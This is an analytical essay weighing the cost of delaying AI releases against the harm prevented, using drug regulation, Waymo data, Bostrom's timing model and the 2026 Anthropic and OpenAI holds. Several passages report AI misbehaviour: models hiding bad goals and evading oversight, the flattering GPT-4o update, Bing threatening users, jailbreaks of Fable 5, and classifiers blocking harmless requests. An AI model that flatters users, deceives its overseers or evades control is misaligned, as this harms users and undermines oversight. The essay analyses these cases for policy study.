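In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a front-runner that uses part of its lead to pause and take extra precautions. He finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. A three-week hold would use up almost a quarter of a three-month lead.

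That calculation assumes that the company makes no technical progress during the delay. If it withholds a model from the public but keeps using it for its own research, its technical lead may not shrink. The lead may even grow, because rivals can't use an unreleased model to speed up their own research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published in mid-2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures, calls these benefits to rivals plausibly the biggest downside of releasing a model. So a company can lose customers to rivals during a delay while extending its technical lead, and an estimate that simply subtracts three weeks from that lead may count a gain as a loss.

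### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the AI systems most like drugs. Regulators decide whether people may use them, human drivers go on killing people in the meantime, and nobody can name the people an earlier release would have saved. They differ from drugs in that their software can improve while people use them, and their failures can injure people who never agreed to ride in them.

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND published *The Enemy of Good*, which models how many lives could be lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars. They ran the model on 500 scenarios, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years.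 By 2070, they have saved 1.1 million lives.

In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which reach buyers only in 2040. People trust these cars more and adopt them faster, so the cars drive 80% of all miles after 30 years. But by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than with early release. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them.

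Very little of this benefit comes from the first cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had done 1% of the driving that year, they would have saved about 37 people. Nearly all the other lives saved depend on forecasts of how quickly people buy the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Kalra and Groves expected the cars to improve faster the more they drove, so in their model an early release also makes later cars safer.

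Kalra still did not recommend approving cars as soon as they were slightly better than people. She worried that a single crash could cause a backlash that halted the industry, which might lead to the most deaths. She thought the right standard was probably somewhere between the two standards, but added that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached either one. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a self-driving company and said he had no influence on the work.

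Neither scenario came true. No company was selling such cars to the public in 2020, and the best evidence now comes from a fleet of robotaxis. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 82% lower, which works out to 841 fewer crashes than people would have had over the same distance. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower.

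Waymo achieved this over less than one ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. A developer can apparently use a small fleet to make a car much safer than human drivers, which weakens the part of RAND's argument that relies on wide release to improve the cars. It does not affect the other part, which is that people die in ordinary crashes during the wait.

The Waymo figures look unusually solid, but using them to calculate a delay cost requires assuming that people would have driven the same distance as Waymo's cars. On that assumption, every million miles that people drive in place of Waymo's cars would result in about three extra injury crashes, and an analyst could multiply from there. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they now drive in California.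 People driving their own cars would not make those empty trips, although taxi drivers would make some of them.

Suppose, as a rough test, that human drivers would have needed to drive only half of Waymo's total distance. They would have had about 511 injury crashes, compared with about 182 for Waymo's cars, so the estimated number of crashes prevented drops from 841 to about 330. Waymo's cars still have far fewer injury crashes, but changing this one assumption removes about 60% of the estimated benefit.

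*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and in a separate incident another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

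The 82% figure can't show whether the ban was a mistake, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. An analyst who multiplied the lost freeway miles by the crash rate on city streets would get a precise delay cost, but it would be based on the wrong kind of road. Even for city streets, the figure only measures past performance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that produced much of the record.

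Waymo's record may be good partly because the company expanded slowly, which is another problem with using it to argue that regulators should have moved faster. Waymo tested its cars on freeways for years before it offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and it paused the service twice in 2026 after cars entered construction zones. A faster rollout would have put less mature software on more kinds of road, and nobody knows how often those cars would have crashed.

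In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (R Street Institute, 2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer point to the more than 278,000 people who died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills on self-driving cars. They invoke the invisible graveyard and say that introducing the cars sooner would have saved many lives. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all the deaths, but don't estimate how many the bills would have prevented. That number is hard to estimate because it depends on how many self-driving cars the bills would have put on the road and how safe those cars were in 2018, and crash figures from 2026 are little help with either.

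### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than people). The main cost of delay in his paper is the deaths of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

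His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives people an average of 40 more years of life. With it, he assumes that their risk of dying each year would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would let them live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

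(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

This is a choice between now and never, however, and a developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate, while about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Roughly speaking, waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies during the wait and would have survived a launch. The best time to wait is

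t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

With an initial risk of 20%, for example, the best delay under the formula is zero if safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year, about eight months at 10%, two and a half years at 50%, and 15 months at 90%. Waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths if progress is very slow, and researchers soon finish most of the work if it is very fast.

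Bostrom then relaxes some of the assumptions. Caring less about the distant future or disliking gambles with one's life generally favours a later launch, while expecting a much better life afterwards favours an earlier one. He also argues that researchers would make the fastest progress on safety just after they had built the system, because they could then test it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching it.

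When Bostrom added imperfect safety tests to the model, the developer's best strategy was to launch soon if the system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. Testing sometimes shortened the expected wait. A good safety review can therefore reduce delay costs as well as harm, because a cautious developer without evidence might hold a safe system for longer.

The result depends heavily on whose losses count. Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In a 2003 paper he also counted future generations, and showed that even a very long delay could then be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. So people who agree on how many would die during a year's delay can still disagree sharply about whether the delay is worthwhile.

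In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration although it had "close to zero relevance for policy". Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. The paper does not recommend any policy, and it lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

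Other critics object to treating these deaths as harm done by whoever causes the delay. If a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure, the disease, not the scientist, kills the patients who die that year. By this reasoning, failing to speed up a benefit is not the same as doing harm, and a developer that launches a dangerous system bears more blame than one that waits.

The usual response is that the patient dies either way, and that someone who forcibly stops a surgeon from operating does harm the patient. This suggests that the objection is stronger for a company that holds back its own model than for a government that forbids a willing company to release one. But the objection is about blame, and the same number of people die whether or not anyone is to blame. Bostrom mostly writes about the cost of waiting, which belongs in the calculation either way. People who accept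 the objection can still give averted harm more weight than the cost of delay, which would lower the break-even probability.

### Learning from use

A delay can also postpone the discovery of harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a government that decides how widely to adopt an AI technology in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ, the technology also does damage d, which is greater than b. The government multiplies second-period benefits and damage by δ, a number below 1, because they come later.

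The important assumption is that harm comes to light only through use. If the technology is harmful, full adoption in the first period is certain to reveal the harm, adoption at half that level has a 50% chance of revealing it, and with no adoption the harm stays hidden.

Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. A government that could not learn anything would adopt the technology only if μ were below 25%. If μ is 30%, full adoption in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But there is a 70% chance that the technology turns out to be harmless and brings another 1 in the second period, which adds 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.63 to the expected value. If it turns out to be harmful, the government stops using it. Adoption therefore has an expected gain of 0.43 over the two periods, despite the expected loss in the first.

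More generally, full adoption is better than none when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0.

With these numbers, that is true as long as μ is below about 39%. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error in the next step of the algebra, which would put the limit at 61%.)

The argument depends on the government being able to stop using the technology. If adoption is permanent, a harmful technology keeps doing damage in the second period, and full adoption in this example goes from an expected gain of 0.43 to an expected loss of 0.38. The argument also fails if laboratory tests would reveal the harm anyway, since the government then learns nothing extra by adopting early. Gans compares each case with what a government would do if it had no way to learn. An optimistic government is one that would adopt the technology even then.

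| How the government learns about harm | If it can reverse adoption | If it can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Waymo's freeway service is close to the ideal case for Gans's argument for early use. Once the company began carrying passengers on California's freeways, regulators saw how its cars behaved near construction work and could stop the service within days. An AI company can likewise withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo an attack that somebody has already planned with its help.

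Gans also leaves out competition between companies and the possibility that AI will concentrate power, and considers only one policymaker. If several countries set policy, each can learn from the others' experience, so each has a reason to let another go first. Similarly, an AI company that considers only its own interests will probably undercount the part of the delay cost that comes from lost learning, because much of what people learn from a release helps its rivals and the public.

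### Models that only the company can use

Most estimates of delay cost assume that nobody uses a model while its release is delayed, but the company's own staff may use it for months, including to build the next model. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this internal use makes some delays dangerous, and that a company should not delay a public release unless it also slows down development and its own use of the model.

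The essay is mainly about AI that could seize power, either for its own goals or on behalf of a few people. It argues that the critical moment comes when a company lets an AI system take over the research that produces its successors. If that system has bad goals, it can pass them on. By the time the company reviews a later model for public release, it may be too late, because that model might be able to hide its goals or outmanoeuvre anyone who wanted to stop it. Delaying only the public release doesn't remove this danger.

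Such a delay also widens the gap between what the company can do and what everyone else knows about. Outside researchers can't study the latest model or use it for safety work, the public and politicians don't see how capable AI has become, and the company gains relative power. Sharing the model with a few partners provides some of the benefits of a public release, but the essay suggests it misses most of them. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally for four months without a public release.

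The essay also gives reasons why delay might be right. Release gives criminals and terrorists access to the model, so delaying the first models that could help cause a catastrophe probably reduces the danger in the short term. Over a few years the effect is less clear, because release also helps defenders and shows people what the risks are. Release also helps rivals catch up, which may speed up the race. And delaying public release might be a first step towards delaying internal use too. The essay still tentatively favours release, but is "far from confident" that policies which delay it do more harm than good.

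The argument is strongest for models that can do a large share of AI research and weakest for those whose main danger is misuse by outsiders. In either case, what a safety review delays affects both the harm it prevents and the cost of the delay. If staff keep using the model, the review prevents only the harm that public use would have caused, and the delay cost has to include whatever outsiders would have discovered or fixed with access.

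The hypothetical company would get $120 million by multiplying its weekly revenue by three weeks, but that figure includes none of this. It looks exact because both inputs are easy to write down. Yet the company's own loss could be a twentieth of that amount or nearly three times as much, and the loss to everyone else could differ again. A company that reports a delay cost should give a range and state, for each end, what it assumes customers, rivals and users would have done.

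## Why do some institutions fear release and others fear delay?

Even a company that knew exactly how much it would lose by delaying could make the wrong decision, because the people who decide rarely feel every loss in full. The mistake an institution fears depends on which losses reach its decision-makers, whether as money, blame or figures in a report. A product manager at an AI company hears about a late launch every day, while an FDA official seldom hears from patients waiting for a drug.

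The basic rule was to hold a system when pH > D, or when the chance of serious harm times its size exceeds the delay cost. To allow for uneven accounts, we can multiply each loss by a visibility weight, meaning the fraction of it that the decision-makers feel. With v_D as the weight on delay and v_H as the weight on harm, an institution holds when

p > (v_D × D)/(v_H × H).

The table uses the same figures as before, a delay cost of $50 million and a possible harm of $1 billion.

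| Institution | v_D | v_H | Holds when the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels both losses in full | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Agency that feels a tenth of the delay cost | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Company that feels a tenth of the harm | 1 | 0.1 | 50% |

These weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real agency or company. Only their ratio affects the decision. An institution that felt a tenth of each loss would still hold at 5%, although it might not work very hard on the estimate.

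The two biases are equally strong, but a single mistake by the company can be much more expensive. When a system has a 1% chance of harm, the agency spends $50 million to avert an expected $10 million of harm, a net loss of $40 million. When a system has a 40% chance, the company accepts an expected $400 million of harm to save $50 million, a net loss of $350 million. The agency could still do more damage overall if it reviewed enough low-risk systems, about nine for every high-risk one in this example.

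### Why prevention earns little credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen detailed case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries such as cars, semiconductors and chemicals. A team that falls behind its target can raise output at once by skipping maintenance, training or documentation, and the machines keep running for a "grace period". By the time they start to fail, the cause is months old, and managers tend to blame the workers instead.

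Managers can learn the wrong lesson even when they watch the results. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who needs six more hours of work a week from each employee. Under pressure, the employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by neglecting maintenance and training. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and overestimates the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three. Companies then promote people who rescue failing projects, and those people promote others like themselves. The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company who had noticed this.

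An AI company that cuts two weeks from a safety review likewise launches two weeks sooner. If serious harm is rare, it may be years before anyone finds out that the review was too short, whereas a factory's machines break down often enough for its managers to learn from it. The case studies explain how sensible managers could keep making the same mistake, but they can't show how common the problem is, since they rely heavily on interviews at companies that had chosen to start improvement programmes.

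A bonus can cause the problem even when the employer understands it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an employee divides their attention between several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. Take two tasks, with t₁ hours spent on the measured one and t₂ on the other. If the employer pays a₁ and a₂ for each hour's worth of work, the employee chooses the hours that maximise

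a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where C is the employee's cost of effort. Moving an hour from the second task to the first leaves C unchanged and raises pay by a₁ − a₂. Since the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first pulls every hour towards it. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do better to pay a fixed salary, provided people will put in reasonable effort without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare this with the argument over paying teachers by test scores, which critics said would lead them to neglect curiosity and writing.

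Their other remedy is to have one person do the easily measured tasks for a large bonus and another do the rest for a salary. In an AI company, this would mean paying the launch team a bonus for shipping on time and having separate reviewers on fixed pay test the model. This protects the testing but not the final decision, because an executive still has to compare the launch team's precise figure with the reviewers' uncertain one.

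Voters may also give more credit for cure than for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in the roughly 3,000 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It tracked changes within each county to remove the effect of lasting differences between counties. When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. On average, the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief.

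Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 figure is an average over past projects. The next project would probably save somewhat less, since governments tend to do the most urgent ones first, but it could save far less than $15 per dollar and still prevent more damage than it cost.

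It is less clear that voters ignored preparedness because they couldn't see its benefits. They rewarded only relief that the government paid directly to individuals, not relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, although cleared streets are easy to see. They also didn't reward large preparedness projects more than small ones. Voters may simply like receiving money, but Healy and Malhotra couldn't properly test whether they would also reward direct payments for preparedness, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

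Some evidence also suggests that voters value prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on research published in 2022, reports that voters are more interested in paying for prevention than earlier work suggested. Healy and Malhotra themselves describe Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the president's party was 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere. The chosen communities may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people will give credit for prevention if they can see it being done.

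### Who can complain

Officials may also lean towards the decision that would draw fewer complaints if it turned out to be wrong. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) describes a regulator who wants to make good decisions but also wants to look competent. She has to decide whether to be tough on an electricity company's prices without being certain of its costs, which the company knows. The company tells the press if she is tough when its costs have risen, but keeps quiet if she is generous when they have fallen.

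A regulator who doubts her own judgement can therefore hide her mistakes by being generous. She won't always do this, because observers would then take any tough decision as a sign of ability, and she would want some of that credit. In equilibrium, able regulators try to get each decision right, and less able ones are generous too often.

Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about their reputation with future employers, and so be more willing to start a price review when a company's costs are falling. If companies were bribing commissioners instead, longer terms should have made reviews rarer, because a bribe would buy more years of favours. The data fitted the first prediction. Leaver calculated that each extra year of term length was associated with household bills about $20 a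 year lower. But that figure is based on a household using about 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly three times what a typical American home uses, so the difference was probably nearer $7.

The bias here favours the regulated company, whereas critics of the FDA complain of a bias against new drugs. Leaver's model can explain both. Injured patients and their doctors can sometimes recognise that the FDA approved an unsafe drug, and an electricity company can recognise a price that is too low. Inside an AI company, staff waiting to launch a model can complain about a hold the same afternoon, but the people it protects don't know they were at risk.

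### The year-2000 bug

Institutions sometimes spend heavily on prevention. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that payrolls, power stations and lifts could fail on 1 January 2000. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on checks and repairs, and estimates of worldwide spending reached $500 billion.

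The Y2K bug caused few problems. Some Medicare payments were late, a few credit-card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a while. This could have been because the repairs succeeded or because the problem had never been serious. In *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the spending had been necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of it had been wasted.

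The sceptics had unusually good evidence, because some places had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe and many small businesses everywhere did almost nothing. All of them had few problems. Quiggin also points to evidence that was available in 1999. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would happen that year, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000, which implied about twice as many failures the following year. But nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied there would be none in 2000.

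The Senate committee's own report also has evidence for the sceptics. Experts had expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests in late 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

In defence of the repairs, The Conversation argues that software companies sent fixes all over the world, so the work of those who prepared also protected those who didn't. The Senate committee adds that some countries did much of their work in the last two months of 1999, that many organisations set their clocks back, and that companies had no incentive to report failures. Quiggin answers that if Italy could rely on other people's fixes, Australia should have done the same.

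That is a good argument about Australia's spending, but it can't extend to every country, because somebody had to write the fixes. The comparison with Italy shows what a country gained from its own extra effort once shared fixes were available. Quiggin is probably right about that gain, especially for small businesses and built-in chips. Nobody knows what would have happened if no one had repaired anything, and governments made little attempt to find out. Australia's official account of a national effort that cost an estimated A$12 billion ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits.

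People did a lot of prevention even though it earns little credit, which Quiggin attributes to one-sided blame. Managers who proposed fixing faults as they appeared would get little thanks for saving money and a lot of blame if a system failed. They ran no such risk if they proposed checking everything, because people could always credit the checks for the lack of trouble. The threat of lawsuits strengthened the incentive to check everything, particularly in the United States.

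People neglect prevention when nobody would connect a failure with their decision. The factory managers whom Repenning and Sterman studied had little incentive to prevent breakdowns, because a breakdown months after a missed inspection was hard to trace to whoever had skipped it. People may overdo prevention when everybody would make that connection. A computer failure on 1 January 2000, for example, would have had an obvious cause, and everybody would have been watching.

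### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, all the numbers OpenAI had supported releasing an update to GPT-4o, and the only evidence against it was that some testers had doubts, as the company described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI later thought the changes had together weakened the main training signal that kept the model from flattering people.

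Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Among the expert testers who had talked to the model, some worried about changes in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh good results against a doubt that nobody had quantified, and it decided to launch.

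The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said launching had been "the wrong call".

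The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to win users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on this test, so the trial could not reveal the fault the training had introduced.

OpenAI then changed its procedure. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations. These changes give more weight to harms that reviewers can describe but can't yet quantify.

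If OpenAI had listened to its testers, it would have recorded that a popular update missed its launch date because a few people had a bad feeling about it. Nobody would have known that the testers were right, which became clear only because the company overruled them and released the update. One case can't show that such doubts are usually correct, and OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. The company could count those cases, since it released the updates and saw what happened.

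### Who has to prove what?

When nobody has a convincing estimate of the harm, the decision often depends on who has to prove their case. The 1962 amendments made drug companies prove that their products worked. In AI, many people have argued that whoever wants to restrict a system should bear the burden of proof.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want AI regulation to be based on evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI in 2024, he said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The venture capitalist Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a narrower position, asking for strong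 evidence of a risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

There is a good case for this view. People can imagine any number of disasters, and a government that acted on all of them would block almost everything. Marginal risk is also the right thing to estimate, because withholding a model prevents no harm if a criminal could get the same help from a search engine.

Requiring a demonstration of marginal risk before holding a release sets v_H in the rule to zero until the evidence arrives, so even a very high probability of harm cannot justify a hold. Requiring proof of complete safety instead sets v_D to zero, and then any chance of harm justifies a hold, however much is lost by waiting. A decision-maker who wants to avoid both extremes has to act on an uncertain estimate.

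Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample, because some harms are easier to study than others. A developer can easily find openly prejudiced statements in a model's answers and train the model to avoid them, while subtler prejudices in how it describes people remain. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how its decisions had led to it. If a company can release its models whenever evidence of harm is missing, it has less reason to look for that evidence. A run of uneventful releases can also make people overconfident, even if some of those releases nearly went badly wrong.

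The paper accuses five of Bommasani's co-authors of failing to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. Undisclosed interests give readers reason to check the argument more carefully, although they don't make it wrong.

Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that help people find and study the risks, and list 15 aims for such rules. The break-even calculation supports this, because only requiring companies to test and report costs far less than stopping a release. If reporting cost $1 million, it would break even with a 0.1% chance of averting $1 billion of harm. Bommasani and his co-authors could accept much of this, since they reserve their high standard for policies that commit a government heavily. The harder disagreement is about rules that would delay or block a release.

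### What would make an AI company more like the FDA?

Legal liability would make a company pay for more of the harm its models do. If courts made the company in the table pay for half the harm, v_H would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the company would hold the model back at a 10% chance of harm instead of 50%. The effect would be smaller for harms that victims couldn't trace to the model, and for disasters so large that the company couldn't pay.

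Liability could also make the company too cautious. The table assumes that the company bears the whole $50 million delay cost, but suppose users bear $30 million of it by going without the model. If the company had to pay for all the harm but bore only the other $20 million of the delay cost, it would hold the model back at a 2% chance of harm, when the right threshold is 5%. It would then be too cautious in the way critics say the FDA is. Fear of lawsuits over the year-2000 bug seems to have had this kind of effect on companies.

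Blame can produce the same caution without liability. FDA reviewers are immune from negligence lawsuits, as *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out, but they still fear hearings and bad press. An AI company would probably become more cautious after a disaster with identifiable victims, but the effect might fade. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern. Part of that drop comes from the difference between naming two priorities and naming one, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

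Blame also depends on people recognising the harm and AI's part in it. OpenAI's users could see the flattery in their own conversations, and the company reversed the update within days. If a model instead helped a criminal find a weakness in a hospital's computers, the hospital and the developer might never learn that AI was involved. More public anger about AI could therefore make a company very careful about embarrassing behaviour but leave it careless about harms that nobody would trace back to it.

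## What was reported when leading AI models were held back in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models several times, and the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. The companies and officials described the hazards that worried them and sometimes how much time was lost. But when they announced these decisions, none of them put a dollar figure on the delay or estimated how much harm it would prevent.

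The decisions also stopped different things. A company can delay a model's public release while its staff keep using it, limit internal use, or stop training. Delaying a release protects people from what the public might do with a model. It doesn't stop the model from breaking out of a test environment or a thief from copying it from the company's computers. Pausing training or tightening internal security addresses those dangers better.

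| Case | Who decided | What stopped, and for how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | General release, from 7 April. A similar model with safeguards came out on 9 June | A leap in capabilities, and safeguards that were not ready |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | All customers' access, from 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July | Fear that foreign military intelligence would use them |
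| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Full public launch, still on hold on 1 July | The government's request |
| Astra | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, a large training run until 28 August, and release until September | A security breach in July, and possible "critical" hacking ability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A launch planned for October, which OpenAI cancelled | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety tests |
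| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | The start of training, for at least six weeks, from November to January | Time to improve security and alignment |

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations only. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, who would use it to make important software more secure. In the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic said it limited the release because of a large increase in capabilities. It wanted better safeguards before a general release and planned to test them first on a less dangerous model.

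In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time, although he was one of the developers without access to the model.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but it has much stronger safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in those safeguards.

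The losses went beyond the nine weeks. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also tuned its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block many requests that were probably harmless. Programmers whose harmless requests are blocked also lose out, and this will continue after the release.

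Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. Outsiders gained access to the model without permission in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), so the restriction may have averted somewhat less than the full harm of a general release.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after the June launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

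News reports describe the suspension as lasting from two weeks to about three. Anthropic received the order on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

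David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. A source close to the company denies this in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

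Officials and Anthropic also disagree about how much the bypass let people do, which matters more for judging how much harm was averted. Officials told FOX Business that it opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. In the company's tests, many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

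Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, because the models tested included some from other companies. The government was less specific. Six days after the order, Duncan (2026) reported that the government had offered no official explanation. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary whose bureau issued the order, told Congress that it was based on the government's own assessment of the danger of letting the model spread. He added that other agencies had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026).

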